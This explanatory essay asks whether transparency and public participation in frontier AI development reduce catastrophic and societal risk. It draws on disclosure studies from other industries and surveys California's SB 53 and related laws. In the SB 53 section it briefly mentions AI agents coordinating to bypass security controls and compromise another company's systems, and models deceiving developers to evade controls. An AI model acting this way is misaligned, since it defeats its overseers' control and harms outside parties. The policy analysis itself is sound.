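# Whether public transparency and democratic participation in AI development reduce catastrophic and societal risk

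## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Only these frontier developers know which data went into their models, what went wrong during training, and how the models scored on internal tests for dangerous abilities. They also mostly decide how much of this to disclose.

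Many researchers, policy analysts and civil society groups regard that arrangement as dangerous and propose two remedies. One is transparency, which means making information about an AI system or its developer available to outsiders. A single release of such information, whether voluntary or required by law, is a disclosure. The other remedy is public participation, in which members of the public, and not only experts or officials, influence decisions about AI through anything from a consultation to a binding vote. Participation is related to democratic oversight, which is the supervision of AI by elected bodies, courts and the agencies that answer to them, but a country can have either without the other.

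### Who makes the claim

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, make a short case for transparency in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024). They still disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed that September, but both worried that the public knows too little about AI development. AI companies say that policy should come from democratic deliberation, but they now rarely publish their leading research, so the public cannot know what it is deliberating about. On this view, the likely results are uninformed laws, no law where one is needed, or world-changing AI systems that only a few companies and officials know about.

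Kokotajlo and Ball proposed four measures. A developer would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, perhaps anonymously through a government institute. It would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow. It would also publish its safety cases (its arguments for why a model will not cause a catastrophe), with redactions where necessary. The law would protect employees who report violations or extreme risks.

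Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) soon took up the argument, drawing on the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio as well as Kokotajlo and Ball. It goes further than Kokotajlo and Ball had, arguing that without binding regulation, transparency is "the only viable check" on what AI companies do. By 2026 Kokotajlo wanted much more than the original four measures. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that his group, the AI Futures Project, was calling for forced transparency as part of a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Some people who share the worry doubt the remedy. A commentator in Fortune (2026) credited OpenAI and Anthropic with disclosing recent security incidents, but added that "a system that depends on voluntary transparency is not a safety system".

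The case for participation comes from a different literature. *Democratizing AI* (Gilman), a review for the research institute Data & Society, draws on anti-poverty programmes and environmental policy to argue that participation, done well, helps to avert harmful impacts. It also warns that badly designed participation can backfire. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that democratic processes could also ease a race between AI powers, in which each side gains by moving faster and spending less on safety. It suggests they could do this by helping a company or state to signal benign intent and find common ground with others. The paper presents this as a belief and does not test it.

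### Who learns what

A call for "more transparency" is too vague to test unless it specifies what information should be disclosed and to whom. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats these as the two core issues. It leans towards the public as the default audience, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm.

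Informing regulators is different from informing the public, and a government can be well informed while its citizens are not. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but declined to publish it. In June, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball had warned of a similar future, in which officials use standards they cannot disclose to test models the public does not know exist.

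Outside evaluators are organisations independent of the developer that test its models or check its safety claims. They may see confidential material, but on the developer's terms. A staff member at METR, one such evaluator, describes those terms in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. METR had to show in advance how each question was relevant to the risk of misaligned AI, so it could not start with a request such as "describe your training process in detail". For months, only a handful of METR's staff could see and discuss everything the companies had sent. When the evaluators could talk to a wider circle, new considerations came up at once.

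Rival developers also read public disclosures, and they have the expertise to spot reckless practices. But some people fear that disclosure could speed up an AI race, because rivals have a motive to copy any practice that is profitable.

A company can make specific promises to inform the public while leaving vague what it will tell governments and other developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the safety frameworks of 12 companies. These frameworks are published policies on which dangers a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. In its framework, OpenAI promises to give the public an account of its testing and of its reasons for each major deployment. But the framework scores 10% on sharing information with peers and government, because it does not specify what OpenAI would share. Anthropic and G42, an AI company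 from Abu Dhabi, score 90% on that item, and seven of the 12 companies score 25% or less. The grades cover only written promises, so a company with a vague policy may still share information with government in practice.

Disclosures differ in content as well as audience. A developer can disclose capabilities (what a model can do), risk assessments (how dangerous the company judges its models and practices to be, which it may publish as a risk report), incidents, or methods. Methods are the most commercially sensitive, and Kokotajlo and Ball deliberately left them out of their proposal, under which a company would announce that it had reached a capability but not how. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) lists intellectual property, exposure to copyright claims, security and privacy as other reasons companies withhold information. Some of these reasons protect the public and some protect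 the company, and an outsider often cannot tell which kind applies.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before the public knows the model exists. It is a hard case for transparency because nearly everything about it is sensitive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes high-level summaries for the public, with redaction or secure audits for the rest. Transparency provisions in California and New York law now determine some of these choices for companies.

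### Why releasing a model's weights is a different matter

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets in its neural network. Anyone who has them can run the model, and open-weight developers let anyone download them. People often call this transparency, and it lets outside researchers examine the model far more closely than they could through a chat window. But the weights come with no account of the training data, the tests the model failed or the incidents that followed its release.

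The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how far the two can come apart. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure. Two open-weight developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81. Three much more influential ones, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, against 40.69 for all 13 companies. (A high score is no certificate of safety either, since the indicators cover energy use and data licences as well as risk.)

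Disclosing risks and releasing weights also carry different dangers. A developer can correct a mistaken risk report but cannot recall weights once they are released. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, makes this point and adds that users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors it. Even the AI Futures Project, which would let outsiders see almost everything that a company's researchers see, would give neither group access to the weights. Someone can therefore consistently demand full disclosure of risks and oppose the release of weights.

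### From being informed to holding power

"Participation" has at least as many meanings. The standard tool for distinguishing them is Arnstein's (1969) *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which drew on American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes to rank eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation, because officials use a committee to win people's support or to "cure" them. Informing, consultation and placation come next. Arnstein calls these tokenism, because citizens may hear, speak and advise while officials keep the right to decide. Citizens can bargain with officials or outvote them only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

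Arnstein's ladder ranks participation by what citizens can insist on, though they may get more than that if officials happen to listen. Two of Arnstein's cases illustrate this. In Providence, Rhode Island, a city official proposed four small playgrounds for the white part of a neighbourhood and two for the black part, though the population was half and half. When black representatives objected, the official gave a long technical answer about costs per square foot, and the meeting endorsed the plan. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed lessons in avoiding overpriced local shops. The residents explained that those shops gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners dropped the lessons in favour of new credit institutions. Neither group of residents held formal power, but the Denver residents changed the decision. The ladder also does not measure whether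 decisions are wise. Arnstein wanted to redistribute power to people who had none, and did not argue that the resulting decisions would be less dangerous.

Ovadya and colleagues built a similar scale for AI, from L0 to L5. At L0, a company or government decides alone. At L1, a democratic process informs the decision, and at L2 it produces a finished rule that stands unless the authority vetoes it through a procedure fixed beforehand. From L3 up, the result is binding. At L4, the process starts automatically when predefined conditions are met, and at L5 the democratic system also decides when and how such processes run. Unlike Arnstein's ladder, the scale comes with a warning that a higher level merely binds everyone to a bad decision if the participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative.

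### Two chains of cause and effect

Transparency and participation are supposed to reduce two kinds of risk. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, enormous damage or lasting loss of human control. For example, a novice might build a biological weapon with a model's help. Bengio and colleagues note that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out. Societal risk is the chance of widespread harm short of catastrophe, such as discrimination, wrongful decisions, financial instability, concentrated power or the spread of AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent.

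For a disclosure to reduce either kind of risk, five things have to happen:

1. The developer releases accurate information, early enough to matter.
2. Someone outside the company understands it.
3. That person or body has both the power and the motive to act.
4. The developer changes course.
5. Harm falls as a result.

Every step can fail. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published safety test results, so for those weeks the first step had not happened. At the second step, Transformer quotes an analyst who read OpenAI's published biological risk tests for one model and still could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk. Advocates discuss the third step least. Under the 2024 proposal, the public and scientists could comment on a safety case, but no regulator could reject it. Pressure on the developer would have to come from elsewhere,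 perhaps from customers, courts, employees or voters.

If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed about one time in six. The real steps are not independent, and some can be bypassed, since a developer that expects hostile readers may behave better before it publishes anything. Still, proof that a company disclosed something establishes only the first step.

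For participation to reduce risk, several things must happen in turn. A group of people must learn enough to form a judgement, and that judgement must favour a safer course than the developer would otherwise have taken. The company or government must then be bound by the judgement or willing to follow it, the resulting code or policy must reflect it accurately, and harm must fall. Disclosure has no equivalent to the step in which people judge which course to take. They may well prefer a cheaper or less restricted product, which could be a legitimate democratic outcome but would not reduce risk.

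### Counting what did not happen

For societal harms, researchers can observe the last step, at least in principle. For example, they can count wrongful decisions before and after a disclosure rule, or compare places with and without one. These counts are often poor. Bengio and colleagues find that AI-enabled fraud and intimate imagery are well documented, but systematic data on their prevalence is scarce. Disclosure also distorts the figures, since a better reporting system can record more incidents even while the true number falls. Better data would ease these familiar problems.

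A decade without an AI catastrophe, however, would be weak evidence that disclosure works. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and that disclosure, if it works, halves it. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 90.4% if disclosure does nothing and 95.1% if it works. An observer who started at 50% should then be only 51% confident that disclosure works, and would need nearly 600 years without a catastrophe to reach odds of twenty to one. The observer also cannot compare the result with a world that had no disclosure.

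Governments have to decide what to do about AI while the technology changes quickly and evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." A government that acts early may entrench a useless or harmful policy, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Advocates of transparency reasonably reply that disclosure produces the missing evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recommend disclosure partly for this reason, but they concede that its effects are "diffuse and indirect" and that it is often insufficient without independent verification. The argument supports disclosure as a way of learning about risk, but whether anyone then reduces the risk depends on the later steps of the chain.

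There can be evidence about catastrophic risk even if no catastrophe has been observed. As Bommasani and colleagues remark, nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. Theory, simulation and comparison with other industries all count as evidence, though none measures catastrophic risk directly. The most useful evidence therefore concerns individual steps by which transparency or participation might reduce that risk, such as an outside evaluator finding a flaw that the company had missed, a developer delaying a release because of what it had to publish, or a near miss leading to a repair. Evidence against the claim would be similarly limited, and would include risk reports that nobody with any power reads, findings that companies acknowledge but ignore, and tests that a developer stops running because it would have to publish the results.

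## How does disclosure change what organisations do?

Restaurants, factories and hospitals have had to publish their failings for decades, and researchers can directly count the harms in those industries. Most of these harms are frequent and small, so they are a poor proxy for an AI catastrophe. But researchers can still use them to see whether organisations behave differently once outsiders know what they are doing.

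Disclosure can lower risk in at least five ways. Customers and investors can take their money elsewhere. Regulators and courts can act on evidence they would otherwise lack. Outside experts can find errors that the organisation missed. Other organisations can learn from an accident and avoid repeating it. Managers may also fix a problem before any outsider reads about it, because they know they will have to disclose it. The information needed differs in each case. A hygiene rating may be enough for a diner choosing a restaurant, but an airline trying to prevent an accident needs a detailed account of what went wrong in an earlier one.

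### The action cycle

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied 18 policies that require organisations to publish specific facts in order to reduce a specific risk or improve a service. They describe the way such a policy works as an "action cycle". An organisation publishes the facts, and the people who use them (shoppers, investors, residents) understand and weigh them. Some then act differently. The organisation notices, works out why, and changes its product or practice.

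The cycle can also fail when an organisation misreads why people have changed their behaviour. A food company may blame a rival's advertising for poor sales of its sugary cereal when shoppers have been reading the label. People can also respond in ways that do no good. If shoppers swap sugary biscuits for fatty ones, the label has had an effect, but Fung and colleagues would not call it effective, because it has not improved anyone's heart health.

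Their main finding is that information has to fit into decisions people already make. It must be worth having, turn up when and where they choose, and be easy to understand. Fung and colleagues rated eight American policies that other researchers had evaluated:

| What organisations disclose | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Highly effective | Investors trade on the figures, and managers watch the share price |
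| Restaurant hygiene grades | Highly effective | Diners see the grade at the door |
| Mortgage lending by race, sex and income | Highly effective | Campaigners and regulators use the data when banks want to merge |
| Nutrition labels | Moderately effective | Many shoppers go by price and taste, or misread the label |
| Toxic releases from factories | Moderately effective | Regulators use the data, but residents and home buyers rarely do |
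| Hazardous chemicals at work | Moderately effective | Workers struggle with the data sheets, but employers use them |
| Deaths after cardiac surgery | Ineffective in Pennsylvania, perhaps moderately effective in New York | Few patients use the ratings, and many doctors distrust them |
| Plant closures and mass layoffs | Ineffective | The notice comes after the company has decided |

The chemicals rule largely failed the workers it was meant for. They could understand only about 60% of the information on the safety sheets, and those who did understand it could not easily change jobs or make their managers change chemicals. Yet in one early survey, 30% of employers had switched to safer chemicals. The sheets were most useful to companies that buy chemicals from other companies.

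These ratings are judgements based on uneven research, and one of the three highest now looks doubtful.

### Did restaurant grades prevent food poisoning?

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within weeks the county voted to make restaurants display the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

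Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection records with restaurants' sales tax data and with hospital admissions across California. They found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score before the grades were introduced, but afterwards restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness also fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California, which suggests that the higher scores were not only the result of more lenient inspections.

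The illness finding became very influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the policy debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Ho and colleagues had planned to use hospital admissions as the main outcome of their own Seattle trial of restaurant grades. These admissions were too rare and erratic for the trial to detect even a 20% effect, so they re-examined the Los Angeles case to see why Jin and Leslie had found one.

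Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs, had hit the south of the state a few years before Los Angeles County introduced restaurant hygiene grades. Cases were already falling by then. In 1998 salmonella fell from 20.0 to 16.1 cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles, but from 20.3 to 12.0 in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. Ho and colleagues then ran the original analysis on southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading policy, and found the same "effect" as in Los Angeles even though there was no new policy to cause it.

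In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but accepted that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of southern California. The southern comparison is more convincing because those counties went through the same outbreak, but it doesn't rule out an effect from grades. When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours, their full model estimated the effect of mandatory grading at zero, but a fall of up to about 18% would still fit the data. In an earlier version of their paper, they wrote that designs that avoid false positives lack the power to detect even substantial effects.

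The findings on scores and revenue still stand, since Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, also found that customers react. Posting hygiene scores online cut purchase intentions by 12% at restaurants with low scores compared with the rest. A prominent alert cut them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to get another. So restaurants respond to customers, at least on the measure that inspectors use, but it is much less certain that fewer people fall ill.

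### Pollution figures that the public hardly used

A 1986 US law requires factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Unlike a restaurant's diners, many of the people who breathe a factory's fumes are not its customers. Likewise, many of the people a dangerous AI model could harm are not its developer's customers.

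Investors reacted at first. Hamilton (1995), summarised by Fung and colleagues, found that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997) followed 40 companies whose shares had reacted strongly. These companies later cut their releases by 1.84 pounds per thousand dollars of revenue, compared with 0.17 pounds for other firms in their industries. They also cut more than the 40 largest polluters did, which suggests they were not simply the firms with the most to cut.

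But the market reaction did not last, and there is little evidence that residents, home buyers or job seekers ever used the data much. Regulators and members of Congress did use it, and some of them had wanted stricter controls for more than a decade but had lacked the figures to argue for them. Executives at some large companies also promised cuts of up to 90% as soon as the law required disclosure, before anyone forced them to reduce pollution. Some said that having to sign the reports had made them look at their total toxic pollution for the first time.

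Reported releases fell by 37% between 1988 and 1993, and by another 10% over the next five years. It is hard to know how much of this fall disclosure caused, because there are no comparable national figures from before the inventory. Some of the fall did not reflect a real improvement, because companies changed their estimating methods or replaced a listed chemical with another that was not necessarily less toxic. The inventory measured releases in pounds, so journalists named the "worst" polluters by weight. This gave companies a reason to reduce weight, even where a smaller quantity of another chemical was doing more damage.

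### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

Such gaming can do serious harm when those being measured control what goes into the measure. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery. It added each surgeon's rate in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but only for what was in their records. A surgeon who examines a patient knows more than the records show, and can improve a published rate by turning away people who look likely to die.

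Early studies found that deaths after bypass surgery in New York fell sharply, and that by 1992 the state had the lowest adjusted rate in the country. But those studies looked only at people who had the operation. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked instead at elderly Americans admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they then had surgery. Surgeons have little influence over who is in that group, because a heart attack is an emergency. The paper compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states between 1987 and 1994.

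After the report cards appeared, the mix of bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to that elsewhere, while the mix of heart attack patients did not. More heart attack patients had bypass surgery, but Dranove and colleagues found that the extra operations all went to people who had not been in hospital during the previous year. Patients who had been in hospital did worse, and their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by roughly 2.3 percentage points. Costs also rose, and the healthier patients who had the extra surgery did not measurably benefit.

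In one survey, 63% of surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

On the positive side, sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. Other research suggests that New York hospitals with very poor ratings improved. Few patients used the ratings, so these hospitals were apparently not responding to a loss of patients, and the improvement would have come through the managers' route. Dranove and colleagues studied only elderly patients in the first few years, and they conclude only that the report cards did more harm than good in the short run. Still, their study is a clear warning about published measures, because the published death rate was falling while some of the patients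 it didn't count were getting worse care.

An AI developer that must publish safety test results could face a similar temptation if it chooses the tests or decides how hard to push the model during them.

### Learning from near misses

Aviation deals with this problem by hiding who made the mistake. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

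The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to a body that could punish them, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over running it. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA accounts of errors and near misses. NASA removes names and other identifying details, alerts the industry to urgent hazards and puts reports in a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

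The database discloses hazards without identifying who was responsible, and it serves a different purpose from a restaurant grade. Nobody can use it to choose a safer airline, which is partly why people are willing to contribute to it. Its effect on safety is hard to measure. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, and the number of voluntary reports is a poor measure of how often things go wrong. The best evidence of its effect comes from individual cases in which someone reported a hazard and someone else then fixed it.

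Reports would also be harder to anonymise in an AI version. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft into the same airports, so an aviation report with the names removed could have come from any of them. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so rivals might easily guess which one had the incident.

### Two tests on algorithms

In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The auditors used pictures of members of parliament from African and European countries, and named the companies whose products they tested, which were IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on anyone else, getting about 21% to 35% of them wrong.

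In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies named in the original audit. Within seven months, all three had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the original audit had left out. Amazon's software was wrong about 31% of darker-skinned women and that of Kairos, a smaller company, about 22%, which was about as bad as the named companies' results before the audit.

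This is good evidence that naming companies worked, though it was not a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos the first time, so there is no way to tell whether they had been improving too. The named companies also knew which kind of test they had failed and could focus on improving their results on it. But the improvements were large and fast, and the auditors needed no access to the companies' code or training data. Outside researchers have also found serious errors in clinical algorithms.

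New York City tried to make audits of this kind routine. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the result, and post a notice with the job listing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

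The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, believes itself exempt or is hiding a bad result. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a published audit showing discrimination could attract lawsuits, so a company's lawyers may consider it safer to ignore the law. The threat of lawsuits, which is supposed to make disclosure effective, here discourages it, and the audits that do appear are likely to be the favourable ones.

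The city did little to change that calculation. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Economic theory helps to explain why New York employers lost so little by staying silent. If information is easy to verify, the best firms will publish it to stand out. The next best must then publish too, or customers will group them with the worst, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Economists call this unravelling, and something like it may have happened in Los Angeles. Where displaying the grade was at first optional, hygiene scores rose almost as much as where it was compulsory, although Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants may have expected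 display to become compulsory. Diners knew that every restaurant was inspected, so a missing grade could look suspicious, whereas a New York job applicant who finds no audit can infer almost nothing.

### Is seeing a system the same as governing it?

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) argues that people who call for transparency often assume that seeing a system is enough to understand and govern it. The paper gives several reasons why this assumption fails. Disclosure achieves little if the people who learn the truth have no power to act on it, and it may leave them cynical. An organisation can bury important information in a mass of documents. Inspecting an algorithm's code may not show how it will behave, because its behaviour also depends on data, on the people who use it and on the institution around it. A system may also change before anyone has finished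 inspecting it.

The cases above support much of this. Workers who read that a chemical was dangerous could rarely do anything about it, and employees who receive sixty days' notice of a plant closure are learning about a decision the company has already made. These cases show that somebody has to be in a position to use transparency, not that it is useless. Los Angeles diners could choose another restaurant. Regulators could already write rules about toxic chemicals, and the inventory gave them the evidence to do so.

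Governing a system also takes less understanding of how it works than Ananny and Crawford's argument might suggest. The face-analysis auditors knew nothing about the software's workings, and diners never see the kitchen. In both cases, someone independent measured the results and published them in a form that was hard to ignore. The quality of that measurement is important. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, found that New York City's inspectors scored so inconsistently that the city's grades were unreliable. Even a reliable measure can mislead if an organisation can improve its score without reducing the harm, as surgeons did by choosing their patients.

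Political support also affects whether disclosure systems last. Fung and colleagues found that these systems tend to weaken over time because the organisations that bear the costs lobby hard, while the people who benefit are scattered. The systems that grew stronger had organised groups representing users and gave at least some of the disclosing organisations a reason to want them. Big food companies, for instance, came to support compulsory nutrition labels because they could charge more for products that the labels made look healthy.

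Ananny and Crawford's point about understanding is harder to answer for the most dangerous AI systems. Auditors can test a product from the outside if its faults are frequent enough to measure, as when software misjudges one photograph in three. They are much less likely to catch a failure that is rare or that occurs only in a model the developer is still using in-house. To learn about those failures, outsiders depend on the developer's own records and some way to check that they are complete.

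## What must frontier AI developers disclose?

In September 2025 California became the first American state to make frontier developers publish some of their safety records and send others to officials, under a law called SB 53. Governor Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, a year earlier, then asked a group of experts for another approach. The report by Bommasani and colleagues recommended that the state "trust but verify" the companies, and SB 53 follows that advice. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, since it relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill also lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it.

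### California's SB 53, step by step

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, gives the law's full text. The law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on "large frontier developers", which are those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with a very capable model but little revenue would therefore escape most of the law, however much it had spent on training.

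SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. Most societal risk therefore falls outside the law. For example, SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report that its model rejects job applicants because of their race.

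A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. But the law does not set any thresholds or define how much risk is too much. The company must also describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it could apparently comply even if it seldom uses them.

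By the time it releases a new model, every frontier developer must publish a short report on basics such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results; doing the same with a model large enough to be covered by the law would now be illegal. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

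Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
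- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, turns into actual harm;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so materially raises catastrophic risk.

The list of incidents that developers must report is narrow. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes a lawyer on an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated, bypassed security controls and compromised an outside company's systems. If an attack like that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage, the developer has to report it only if the agents also deceived the developer. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*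 (2026), it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the threshold, and much of what is known about these incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports.

The public will see little of what developers report. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce a yearly summary for the legislature and the governor, with the incidents anonymised and combined. This partly resembles aviation's approach to near misses, except that NASA also publishes individual reports that pilots can learn from.

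The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the whistleblower monthly updates and show the reports to directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law, and the new rules do not protect employees who go to a journalist.

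Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company in the "large" class. For a company the size of OpenAI or Google, the bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

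### Rules elsewhere

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in late 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, describes the laws of all three states as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The White House prefers voluntary commitments, and President Trump signed an accord on them in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

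| Rule | Main duties | Who receives the information | Deadlines and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and release reports, report incidents, summarise internal risk | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework, report incidents | The public and a state office | Incidents within 72 hours, from January 2027; up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
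| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents, have an independent third party audit safety practices | The public, the state and the auditor | A binding law, signed in July 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Write a framework and a report on each model, report serious incidents | Mainly the EU's AI Office | Incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity; fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
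| White House accord | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor | The auditor | By 31 December 2026; no legal penalty |

A company with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million in California. The EU requires companies to give most of the detail to a regulator, whereas California requires them to publish their frameworks and gives state officials only a small role in dealing with them.

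Illinois has gone furthest of the three states. It is the only American jurisdiction that requires an independent audit of a developer's safety practices, according to Dunne (2026) in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Otherwise the state laws are so alike that Dunne suspects deliberate coordination, and the consultancy KPMG (2026) thinks they could become a de facto national standard. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, also sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

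### How good are the frameworks?

If these laws rest on published frameworks, much depends on what companies put in them. SaferAI, a non-profit, graded the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, uses 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. SaferAI scored every company on every criterion and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

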